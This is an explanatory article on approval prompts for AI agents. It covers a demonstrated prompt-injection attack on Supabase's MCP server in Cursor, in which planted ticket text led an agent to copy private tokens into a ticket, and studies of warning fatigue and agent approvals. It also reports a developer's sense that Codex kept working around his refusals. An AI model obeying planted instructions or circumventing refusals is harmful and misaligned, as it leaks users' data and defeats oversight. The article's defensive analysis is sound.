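Supabase provides databases to application developers. In mid-2025, the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack through Supabase's MCP server in Cursor (Willison, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, 6 July 2025). The attacker posed as a customer and filed a support ticket containing planted instructions. Later, a developer asked Cursor's agent for the latest tickets.

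Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a retelling by a company that sells access controls for MCP servers, gives the order of the agent's steps:

1. It loaded the structure of the database.
2. It fetched the messages in the newest ticket, including the planted instructions.
3. It read every row of a private table of access tokens for other services.
4. It wrote those rows into the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read.

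The database had row-level security rules, which limit the rows each kind of user can see. These rules restricted the attacker to their own tickets. But the agent connected through a service role that the rules do not apply to, so it did not violate any database permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who isn't authorized to do something tricks an authorized program into doing it for them.

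Neither Willison nor Pomerium reports which calls the developer approved, which were pre-approved, or what Cursor displayed. In September 2025, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* listed Cursor among the clients that required manual approval for each tool call. With that setting on, the developer would have had to approve both the query that read the tokens and the query that wrote them into the ticket.

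The developer would have learned very little from the tool's name. In Supabase's 2026 documentation, a single tool, `execute_sql`, runs all kinds of queries in SQL, the standard database language. A harmless search for tickets and a query that copies private tokens can therefore both be calls to `execute_sql` that differ only in their SQL. If the tool worked the same way in the demonstration, a developer who had permanently allowed it to read tickets would also have allowed the theft.

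A developer who read the SQL had a better chance of noticing the attack. The query in the third step had to name the table of tokens, which has nothing to do with a request for the latest tickets. The fourth step could have been harder to judge. Writing a message into a support ticket is ordinary, and if the query contained only the copied values, the developer would have seen a reply with some long strings in it, whose source was in the previous call. Supabase also warned that a client might display part of a call off screen, and that user fatigue "will happen".

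By September 2025, Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and had tested this on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. It had also experimented with classifiers, models that sort content into categories, to detect dangerous text. It concluded that these measures had reduced the risk without eliminating it, and said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

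The company's main advice was to keep agents away from production data, the live data of a working application. For developers who run the whole system, it suggested CaMeL, a design in which one model handles untrusted data and another controls the actions. This directly addresses the effect of instructions in a ticket, because the model that chooses the actions doesn't read the ticket. Cursor users couldn't just switch this on, since Cursor's agent read the tickets and issued the queries in the same conversation.

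Willison pointed out that a read-only connection would have stopped the attacker from getting the data out through the ticket, because the agent could not have written to it. In July 2026 Supabase recommended read-only mode by default and restricting the server to one project. Both are options in the server's web address, and a connection without them can write to the database and reach every project in the account. Willison had also asked for plainer warnings, and by 9 November 2026 Supabase had documented a similar support-ticket attack and told users to review every tool call.

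According to the documentation from November, the server can also prompt the user to confirm SQL that it detects as destructive, if the client supports such requests. Other SQL runs without this extra confirmation, so it would probably not have stopped the demonstrated attack, in which the third step only read data and the fourth only added a message. Users can turn the confirmation off, and some clients can answer it automatically. Supabase calls it a guardrail and tells users not to treat it as a security guarantee.

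Supabase asks for confirmation more often with notebooks, which are saved collections of database queries. It asks before running a notebook if any of the selected queries does more than a plain read, so a query that added a message to a ticket would trigger a prompt. The form shows how many parts of the notebook modify data and how many are destructive. These counts come from the queries, so they would be the same whether the developer had asked for the change or a customer's ticket had led to it.

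## What did studies of browser warnings and phone permissions find?

Browsers and phones asked people to approve risky actions long before AI agents did. In the largest study, of more than 25 million browser warnings, most people heeded most kinds of warning, although many security engineers had assumed that people would click through any warning to get on with their work. Permission screens on Android phones were much less effective, and a permission someone granted once often didn't match what they wanted later.

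### Permissions on Android's install screen

Up to version 5.1, Android listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people used this list. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online in September 2011. A month later they watched 25 people install apps on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security.

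In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, the researchers could assess the attention of 24 people, and 4 of them looked at the permissions. Another 10 knew about the permissions list but didn't look, and the remaining 10 didn't know it existed, although Android showed it at every installation. Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps requested some permission, and one participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it.

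Most people also misunderstood the permissions. Of the 302 survey respondents who answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, only eight got all three right. In the laboratory, Felt and colleagues asked each person whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Four thought permission to read the phone's state included sending texts, and two thought the same of internet access. Android had 134 permissions at the time, including a separate one for sending texts. To rule out texting, a user had to know that this permission existed and notice that it was missing from the app's list. Someone who reads a list of an agent's tools has a similar problem, because the list doesn't show what each tool is unable to do.

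People overstated their caution. In the survey, 56.7% said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions, but only five of the laboratory participants (20%) could describe such an occasion in detail. Two of those five could explain few or none of the permissions on their own phones, so they had rejected apps over permissions they didn't understand.

Android's designers had put the permissions on a single screen because they feared that "over-prompting the user causes the user to start saying 'OK'". People dismissed that screen too. Felt and colleagues recommended removing low-risk permissions from it and describing the rest by what could go wrong, for example "use your data plan" instead of "full Internet access".

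### Accepting out of habit

People can bring habits from one program's dialogs to another's. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Fewer people consented when the request was worded politely or the buttons made the choice sound voluntary. People accepted more readily when the dialog looked like a licence agreement, the long legal text that many programs make users accept before continuing.

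Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had taught people to accept anything that resembled one. They used response times and visits to the help page to tell careful answers from automatic ones. They had no record of how many licence agreements each person had accepted, so they inferred the link to past experience. The inference is plausible, and it implies that people who use other programs that prompt all the time can still answer carelessly in a client that seldom prompts. The participants were users of a privacy tool, who presumably cared more than most about what they agreed to.

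Later experiments with cookie notices, which many European websites display to comply with the EU's data protection law, found that the choice of buttons also matters. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested consent dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a highlighted default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often.

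*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower left of the screen, and more of them accepted tracking when the notice offered a plain yes or no than when they had to allow each category separately. Whether people click "accept" therefore depends partly on how the dialog is laid out. The same is likely true of "always allow", particularly in a client that makes it the most prominent button.

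### Do 90% of people click through browser warnings?

A browser shows an SSL warning when it can't verify the certificate a website uses to prove its identity. SSL is the older name for the system that secures web connections. The warning may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but it also appears when a site owner has let a certificate expire.

The often-repeated figure of over 90% of people clicking through these warnings comes from a 2009 laboratory experiment by Sunshine and colleagues with 100 participants, which *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviewed. On a bank's website, 90% of participants clicked through in both Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. On a library's website, the rates were 95% and 100% respectively. In Firefox 3, which had replaced a small dialog with a full-page warning, the rates were 55% for the bank and 60% for the library.

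In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt collected data on 25,405,944 warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users on their own computers. These users had agreed to share usage statistics. The table shows the percentage of warnings they clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may imitate another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
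| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So the 90% claim was wrong for both browsers in 2013. Chrome users ignored the warning about a certificate from an unknown issuer more often than any other SSL warning, but still only 81.8% of the time. The Firefox figure for SSL is the least reliable in the table because it comes from a pre-release version and a much smaller sample, while Chrome's comes from 16.7 million warnings. People who share usage statistics may be less cautious than others, in which case the true rates would be lower still.

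The laboratory setting probably explains part of the gap. When other researchers repeated the 2009 experiment, 46% of their participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 experiment with 57 participants, 53% clicked through an SSL warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. An experiment on agent approvals could overstate carelessness in the same way if participants are protecting an invented mailbox.

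Clicking through can also be reasonable. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so almost nobody had a good reason to ignore them, but SSL warnings were often false alarms. According to earlier work that Akhawe and Felt cite, 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a warning because their owners had misconfigured them. In both browsers, people were most likely to ignore SSL warnings, which were also the most often wrong.

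The 37-point gap between the browsers' SSL rates has several possible causes. Chrome didn't let users bypass SSL warnings on some important sites, such as Google and PayPal, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman.

Firefox also remembered exceptions and Chrome did not, so the same behavior could produce different click-through rates. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one faulty site after a warning and visits another nine times despite the warning. In Firefox, the user sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the user sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

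Approval rates for agents need the same caution. Once a user clicks "always allow" for a tool, the calls they would have approved no longer count towards the rate. The rate can therefore fall even as the agent runs more calls without asking.

In Firefox, the box that made an exception permanent was ticked by default. Users unticked it 21.3% of the times they opened the dialog. As Akhawe and Felt argue, this is a sign that some people were thinking about their choice, but it also means that most people kept the permanent exception the browser suggested.

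Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 34.8% of its phishing warnings, compared with 7.1% and 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warning, and Akhawe and Felt had no direct measure of skill. Still, developers were among the first heavy users of agents, and these figures give little reason to expect their expertise to protect them.

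### Habituation

Habituation, the loss of attention to a repeated stimulus, doesn't require a decision, so people can intend to read every warning and still stop taking in the words. It differs from a considered judgement that a particular warning is usually false, though both lead to a quick click.

The browser data are consistent with habituation but don't prove it. Chrome users clicked through about half of the warnings about unknown issuers, the most common error, within 1.7 seconds. Reaching the same share took 2.2 seconds for certificates with the wrong name and 2.7 seconds for expired ones. Akhawe and Felt interpret the difference as fatigue, because people were fastest with the error they saw most often. But people who regularly visit a site with a self-signed certificate, which triggers the unknown-issuer warning, also have good reason to click quickly. An expired certificate is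 more surprising because it usually appears on a site that worked the day before.

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues did this with brain scans. In an experiment published in 2015, activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition. In a later experiment, they combined scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days, but it fell more slowly for warnings that looked different each time.

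Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller in the group whose warnings varied in appearance. For prompt designers, this is better evidence than the scans because it measured what people did, not only where they looked. Changing a dialog's appearance can keep people reading it for longer, but it doesn't give them more information.

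### Asking on first use

Android 6.0 adopted the method iPhones already used. The phone prompts the user the first time an app requests a type of sensitive data, such as location, and then applies the answer to every later request by that app for the same type of data. This is the closest precedent for "always allow" in an agent, because an answer given in one situation also covers situations the user hasn't seen yet.

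In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected resources. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, for example because the screen was off. Earlier research had recommended that phones ask at the time of use for only 12 permissions, including those for location and text messages. Apps used even these about 213 times an hour per person, so a phone could not ask every time.

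At the end of the week, the participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made one of these requests. They wanted to block 35% of 423 requests, in about half of those cases because they thought the app didn't need the data for its task. Their reasons often depended on when the request was made. A person might share their location while searching for a bus stop, but be surprised that the app was still reading it hours later. Wijesekera and colleagues therefore argued that a person's answer the first time an app asks is a poor guide to later requests.

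In a second study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues measured this. About once a day, they asked 131 people, through their phones, whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The answers had no effect on the app. Over an average of 32 days, the participants answered 4,224 questions and said they would have denied 60% of the requests. The researchers then compared each person's first answer for an app and a permission with their later answers for the same pair.

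For the median participant, the first answer matched 84.6% of the later ones. The average conceals two quite different groups:

- 53% of participants allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything. Their first answer matched 93.3% of later ones.
- 47% varied their answers with the situation, depending for example on whether they could see that the app was running. Their first answer matched only 64.5% of later ones.

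The high figure for people who always give the same answer doesn't necessarily mean that "always allow" serves them well. Someone who approves everything without reading will also match their first answer every time, so the setting would score perfectly for them on this measure.

Wijesekera and colleagues call their figures an upper bound because Android also asks about requests that don't reveal anything sensitive, and the answer to one of these then governs requests that do. They also report that in their 2015 data, asking on first use failed to meet expectations more than half the time, which is far worse than the later study's median match of 84.6%. Differences between the studies could explain the gap. The earlier study had fewer participants, who judged requests from screenshots days later. The later one asked mostly about frequent requests and took a median across participants, half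 of whom hardly varied their answers. The 64.5% figure is probably more useful for anyone whose answers depend on what an agent is doing at the time.

Narrower grants didn't help much. The researchers simulated a phone that asked separately about requests made while the app was visible and while it was hidden. The number of prompts rose from about 12 to 16 per person over the study, but the phone's decisions still matched the choices of people who judged by context only about 64% of the time. Taking account of which other app was on the screen raised the match only to 66.7%, with about 17 prompts. So the phone could not easily turn the details that mattered to these people into a fixed rule.

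The researchers proposed a classifier that learned from a person's past answers and asked only when it was unsure. They report that the whole approach predicted users' decisions with 96.8% accuracy. In one test, a version that used each person's past refusals reached a median accuracy of 92.2% overall, but 75.5% for people who judged by context. The researchers assumed that no app would try to trick the classifier. That assumption may be acceptable on phones, but deception is the main danger for an agent that reads strangers' text.

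### Designs that changed what people did

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards leaving the site, making the safe option prominent and the risky one less so. In a field experiment, the new design increased the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it in Chrome 37, the share rose from 37% to 62%. Google's researchers had also tried to help people understand the warning better but failed, so the redesign worked mostly by making the safe choice easier.

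A designer can highlight the safe choice only if it is known in advance. Leaving the site is nearly always safe when an SSL warning appears, but an agent would be useless if the user refused most of its calls, so a client can't highlight "Deny" on every prompt. It could do so for a few kinds of call that users rarely want, such as sending a file to an address they have never written to.

Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Around 85% of people who opened the last dialog in Firefox's SSL warning confirmed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and that further clicks only carry out that decision. A second confirmation prompt on a tool call may fail for the same reason.

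Where the warning placed information made more difference. Chrome stated the type of SSL error in the main text of its warning, and click-through rates ranged from 57.4% to 81.8% across common errors. Firefox gave the type only in its last dialog, where confirmation rates barely varied. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" for further details on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and none of the Firefox users in the sample opened "Technical Details". If an agent client makes users expand a panel to see a tool's inputs, most will probably approve without seeing them.

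In experiments published in 2013 and 2014, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to force people to look at the most important text in a dialog. Participants answered the same dialog repeatedly before one field in it changed. With an ordinary dialog, many repetitions cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Two other designs made people interact with the field before they could continue, and with these the repetitions caused no significant drop. The dialogs were artificial and participants had no other work to protect, but the task quite closely resembles answering an agent's prompts, where one value can change in an otherwise familiar box.

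Other designs reduce the number of interruptions. In 2020 Google began replacing Chrome's pop-up requests to send notifications with a small icon, for people who usually refused such requests and for sites whose requests most visitors refused. This works because users lose almost nothing by ignoring a notification request. If an agent's request to send an email were shown only as an icon, the agent would have to wait until the user noticed it or go ahead without an answer.

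### What carries over to agents

People become habituated to repeated warnings, so we should expect the same with agents' approval prompts, where the conditions are worse. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Chrome installations that showed any SSL warnings showed an average of 3.7 in about a month. In the three-server example, a client that asks before every call shows four prompts for a single summary of new tickets. Most prompts in a normal working day will also be harmless, which makes them more like the SSL warnings that people had often learned to ignore, with good reason, than the malware warnings that they heeded.

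Phone studies also understate the problem with permanent approvals. An app's requests come from its developer's code, and their purposes change little from day to day. An agent can call an MCP server's tool with different arguments every time, and anyone whose text the agent reads may influence those arguments. Among phone users who paid attention to context, a first answer matched only 64.5% of later wishes. A permanent approval for an email tool could match fewer, but only experiments with agents, which researchers began to publish in 2026, can measure the difference.

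The effect of varied content is harder to predict. Browser warnings repeat nearly the same words, while each prompt from an agent has its own file name, address or query. These new details might slow habituation, as changes in appearance did in the study by Vance and colleagues. But those changes were designed to be conspicuous. In an agent's prompt, the frame and buttons stay the same and only small technical text changes. This is closer to the ordinary dialog in Bravo-Lillo's study, where most participants missed the change.

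His remedy also assumes that the dialog shows the fact the user needs to make the decision. A client could make the user retype the recipient's address before an email is sent, which would probably help the user notice an unfamiliar address. It would not help in Hossain and colleagues' accounting example, where the user told the agent to send the auditor only summary totals. The user would retype the auditor's correct address and still send the raw invoices.

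## How often do people approve agent actions they should refuse?

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 86% of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command that appeared among routine approval prompts. Everyday approval rates are also very high, but they are much weaker evidence of how carefully people read the prompts.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%. It didn't explain the increase or say whether it had calculated both rates the same way. Claude may have made fewer requests that users objected to.

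Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate on its own is weak evidence of that, because most of an agent's requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. If 5 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those five and still approve 99.5% of requests, which is more than 97%.

A user with a 97% approval rate refuses 30 of every 1,000 requests. If five of those 1,000 requests are dangerous, the 30 refusals could include all five or none, since people also refuse harmless requests, such as when the agent is about to edit the wrong file. A researcher has to know which requests were dangerous to tell a careful user from a careless one.

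Claude Code users refuse much more often when Claude presents a plan for its work, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny, and it does suggest that people will push back when a question seems worth their time. But a plan can be wrong in many more ways than a single command, and users may reject a reasonable plan just to get a better one. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% is probably because plans more often contain something to object to.

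### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested the classifier that reviews tool calls in auto mode on the same commands.

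The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in the table, for commands that both blocked and commands that both allowed, are calculated by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
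| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could block a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier blocked alone. People blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that were hard for the classifier to recognise seem to have been hard for people too.

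A program that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Anthropic's results don't include the number of harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the same sessions, so they don't show how much useful work each would have stopped.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. Unless it chose at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

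*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, although it studied code review, which is slower than answering a prompt. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first.

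Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so their code may have deserved more approvals and fewer comments. Even in the later reviews, reviewers approved the agents' code little more than a third of the time, far below 97%.

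People may catch dangerous commands in their own work more often than 13.6% of the time. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have clicked through because they felt safe, as participants did in laboratory studies of browser warnings. The real rate could also be lower, because people may take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and an attacker would choose a less obvious command.

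Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting auto mode, and its post doesn't include the commands or the raw data. Willison, commenting the next day, readily accepted that people stop reading confirmations, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

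Anthropic's experiment tested single commands, which were local violations in Hossain and colleagues' terms. It didn't test attacks that pass through several servers, or any cumulative violations, such as the email of raw invoices to the auditor. People would presumably catch fewer than 13.6% of cumulative violations.

### Several prompts in one attack

An attack through several servers can raise several prompts, and one refusal may be enough to stop it. Suppose the planted instructions in the three-server example make the agent search the user's documents, open one and email it, and the client asks before each of these calls. If the user catches each call with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal is

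1 − (1 − *p*)³

If an attack needs three approvals and the user refuses each prompt at the experiment's average rate of 13.6%, the user stops the attack 35.5% of the time. At the late-session refusal rate of 5%, the user stops it 14.3% of the time. A single prompt early in a session, with a 17% chance of refusal, would stop the attack slightly more often than three late prompts.

The three decisions are probably not independent, because the same person answers every prompt. If 13.6% of users read every prompt and the rest read none, only 13.6% of attacks would fail, however many prompts appeared. A user who has accepted that the agent needs background documents is also already inclined to accept the next step. On the other hand, a request to send an email right after a private document was opened might make a user suspicious even if they had approved the earlier calls. On balance, 35.5% is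 probably too high an estimate of the share of attacks that would fail, especially as a document search looks far more innocent than the commands in the experiment.

The calculation also assumes that a refusal ends the attack, but an agent may try another way to do what was refused. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

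### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more widely recruited ones. The 107 who continued to the questions about permissions could choose several answers:

- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved them by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.
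- 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely.

The answers are not fully consistent, since 70.1% said in reply to another question that they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully.

Almost everyone in the survey (98.1%) was more willing to allow read-only access. Checking write requests more closely is sensible, and many clients are built on the same idea. In the three-server example, however, a user with this habit might let the agent open the private document and start paying attention only when it asks to send the email. Two thirds of respondents also said they were less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task, which would help with the document if they noticed the mismatch.

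One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a real preference. A client that learned from such users' past clicks could therefore repeat their careless approvals automatically.

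Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools, the category that best describes calls to MCP servers.

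Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent generated, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code can't replace checking the agent's actions, because an agent can read a secret or send a file without leaving any trace in the code.

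Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who follow security news may be more willing to admit to their own lapses, so the gap doesn't show that reading about incidents makes people careless.

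Both surveys relied on self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited online. People tend to describe their own behaviour favourably, as Android users did when Felt and colleagues asked them about permissions. People may also be unaware of their lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 AI users, found that people could describe times when they had checked an agent less carefully, but might not notice it as it happened. The true share of developers who approve by default is therefore probably above 20.6%.

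### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned an agent against them. The 303 participants each completed three everyday or professional tasks, such as answering email or choosing between job candidates, using an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. The instructions presented the tasks as ordinary work and didn't mention a security test.

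Each participant received one of three kinds of warning. After the tasks, the researchers asked them whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the session | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply from the agent | 20.0% |
| An alert that stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

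Three quarters of the participants who had to acknowledge an alert before continuing still reported nothing unusual. Li and colleagues say that only 2.7% correctly described the attack, a figure that seems to refer to the group given the opening notice.

The alert gave people a reason to check the agent's work, but they still had to find what was wrong, so it helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, it raised the share who noticed something from 9.8% to 50%. In the email task, where checking took more effort, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

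The warnings also made some participants who missed the attack trust the agent more, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system. Approval prompts could plausibly reassure people in the same way. Participants who had rated themselves highly at spotting problems with AI noticed something no more often (8.0% of the time) than those who had rated themselves lower (8.9%).

These percentages measure how many participants noticed rather than how many would have refused, since they didn't have to approve each of the agent's actions. Participants also answered from memory after finishing all three tasks. Li and colleagues did not include a group with a normal agent, so some of the people who answered "unsure" might have said the same about an agent that worked properly. The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall result because the paper gives group sizes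 of about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

### Fatigue and lack of information

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports about agents and files, and separates fatigue from lack of information as reasons for harmful approvals. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six involved both. In one uninformative prompt, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

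In some of the 80 cases, the users had deliberately switched off all prompts, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds per session, so not every case was a failure of attention. Fatigue may still have driven that choice. Incident reports leave out careless approvals that did no damage, so the counts can't show how common inattention or switching off prompts is in ordinary use.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. Fatigue from answering prompts during the session can explain that fall, but not most of the early misses. Some testers had probably brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other programs, and some may have felt safe in a test environment.

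Others may have read the command without understanding it. The classifier recognised 89% of the dangerous commands, so there was usually enough evidence for a reviewer with the right knowledge to spot the danger. A person who doesn't know what a command does gains little from seeing it in full. In one of the arrangements Yan tested, users saw fewer prompts for actions beyond what they had asked for, yet approved more of those actions, so the number of prompts isn't the whole explanation.

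Uninformative prompts can also cause fatigue. Someone who reads 20 prompts without learning anything useful has little reason to read the next one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* similarly concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts together drive users to allow everything. To separate the effect of the number of prompts from the effect of the information in each, researchers would have to vary the two independently. Anthropic did not deliberately vary either, and Li and colleagues changed the form of the warning without changing how much participants could learn about where an action came from.

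## Does it help to ask less often, or to set rules in advance?

Asking less often saves users effort, but there is little evidence that it helps them stop harmful actions. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, participants who wrote rules in advance saw 39% fewer prompts than those asked to approve each action, but they let more unwanted actions through.

Each remedy in the table removes prompts in a different way. The last column shows how each would work for the user who has connected ticket, document and email servers.

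| Remedy | Prompts it saves | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Grant that expires with the chat | Repeats within one conversation | The whole attack, if the user allowed the file and email tools earlier in the same chat |
| Grant limited to certain arguments | Routine recipients, folders or dates | A private document sent to an approved recipient |
| Approval of a plan | Every step in the plan | Planted text that changes the contents of a planned email |
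| Checkpoints within a task | Every step between checkpoints | An email that leaves before the next checkpoint |
| Rules by consequence | Categories set to "allow" or "never" | Any email if the rule for sending is "allow", and any email the user approves if it is "ask" |
| Answers predicted from past choices | Requests the model is confident about | A file read that resembles earlier ones the user allowed |

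### Narrower grants

A Cursor user had asked for approvals that expire when the chat ends, which would limit how earlier approvals can combine. With three servers of ten tools each, permanently approving every tool opens 144 paths from a read tool on one server to a write tool on another. If the user approves only one read tool and one write tool per server during a chat, there are 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6 such paths, and they close when the chat ends.

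However, the attack can happen within a single chat. A user who allows the email tool to send a colleague the ticket summary also removes the prompt that could stop a theft ten minutes later. And because the prompts return in every new chat, someone who opens many short chats avoids few of them.

A grant can also cover only certain arguments. Yan cites a system called Conleash, which reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. *AC4A* (2026) describes grants for particular resources and dates. A user can ask in plain words to give the agent access to July's calendar, and a language model turns the request into a formal permission that the user can edit before adding it. When the system denies access, it shows which part the existing grants don't cover, so the user can add only that part.

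This would solve VS Code's problem with third-party tools, whose inputs it can't interpret, but only if someone describes those inputs. In *AC4A*, each application has to supply its own resource types and the code that relates a call to a permission. Narrow grants also accumulate. If a user grants access to October and later to a wider period, both permissions can remain, and the user has to keep track of the overlap because removing one doesn't necessarily end the access.

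A grant limited to known recipients would stop the agent from emailing an attacker's address, but the agent in the accounting example could still send raw invoices to the auditor, whose address the user had approved.

### Approving a plan

With plan approval, the agent lists its steps before it starts and the user approves them together. For the ticket summary, the plan would be to list the new tickets, read them and write the summary. The agent writes the plan before it reads any tickets, so text planted in them can't affect it. If the client blocks every call outside the plan, the agent never opens the private document, even if the user notices nothing wrong. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which may mean that people read plans more carefully.

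This works only if the client enforces the plan, since the agent may not follow it otherwise. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep enforcing their limits when an agent changes its plan, and separate what the agent may do from what the user asked for.

Agents often have good reason to change a plan, for example when a ticket refers to a log file that nobody had mentioned. But the agent revises the plan after reading the ticket, so a stranger may have influenced the revision. A user who has to approve the revision must again judge a request without knowing what led to it.

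Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose a framework that generates a security policy for each task just before it is needed, which a person can check. They argue that handwritten policies and confirmations were good enough for earlier software, but won't scale to assistants that do many kinds of task. A generated policy could forbid all email while the agent summarizes a ticket, which is stricter than most standing settings. But the user would have to read a new policy for every task, and could tire of that too.

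Plans are weakest for open-ended work such as fixing bugs from a list of reports, because the plan can't specify fixes that depend on what the reports say. Even a specific plan may not prevent a violation. If the plan is "Total the invoices and email the result to the auditor", the user wants to send only the total, but a client that checks only the tool and the recipient would let the agent attach the raw rows.

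### When to check during a task

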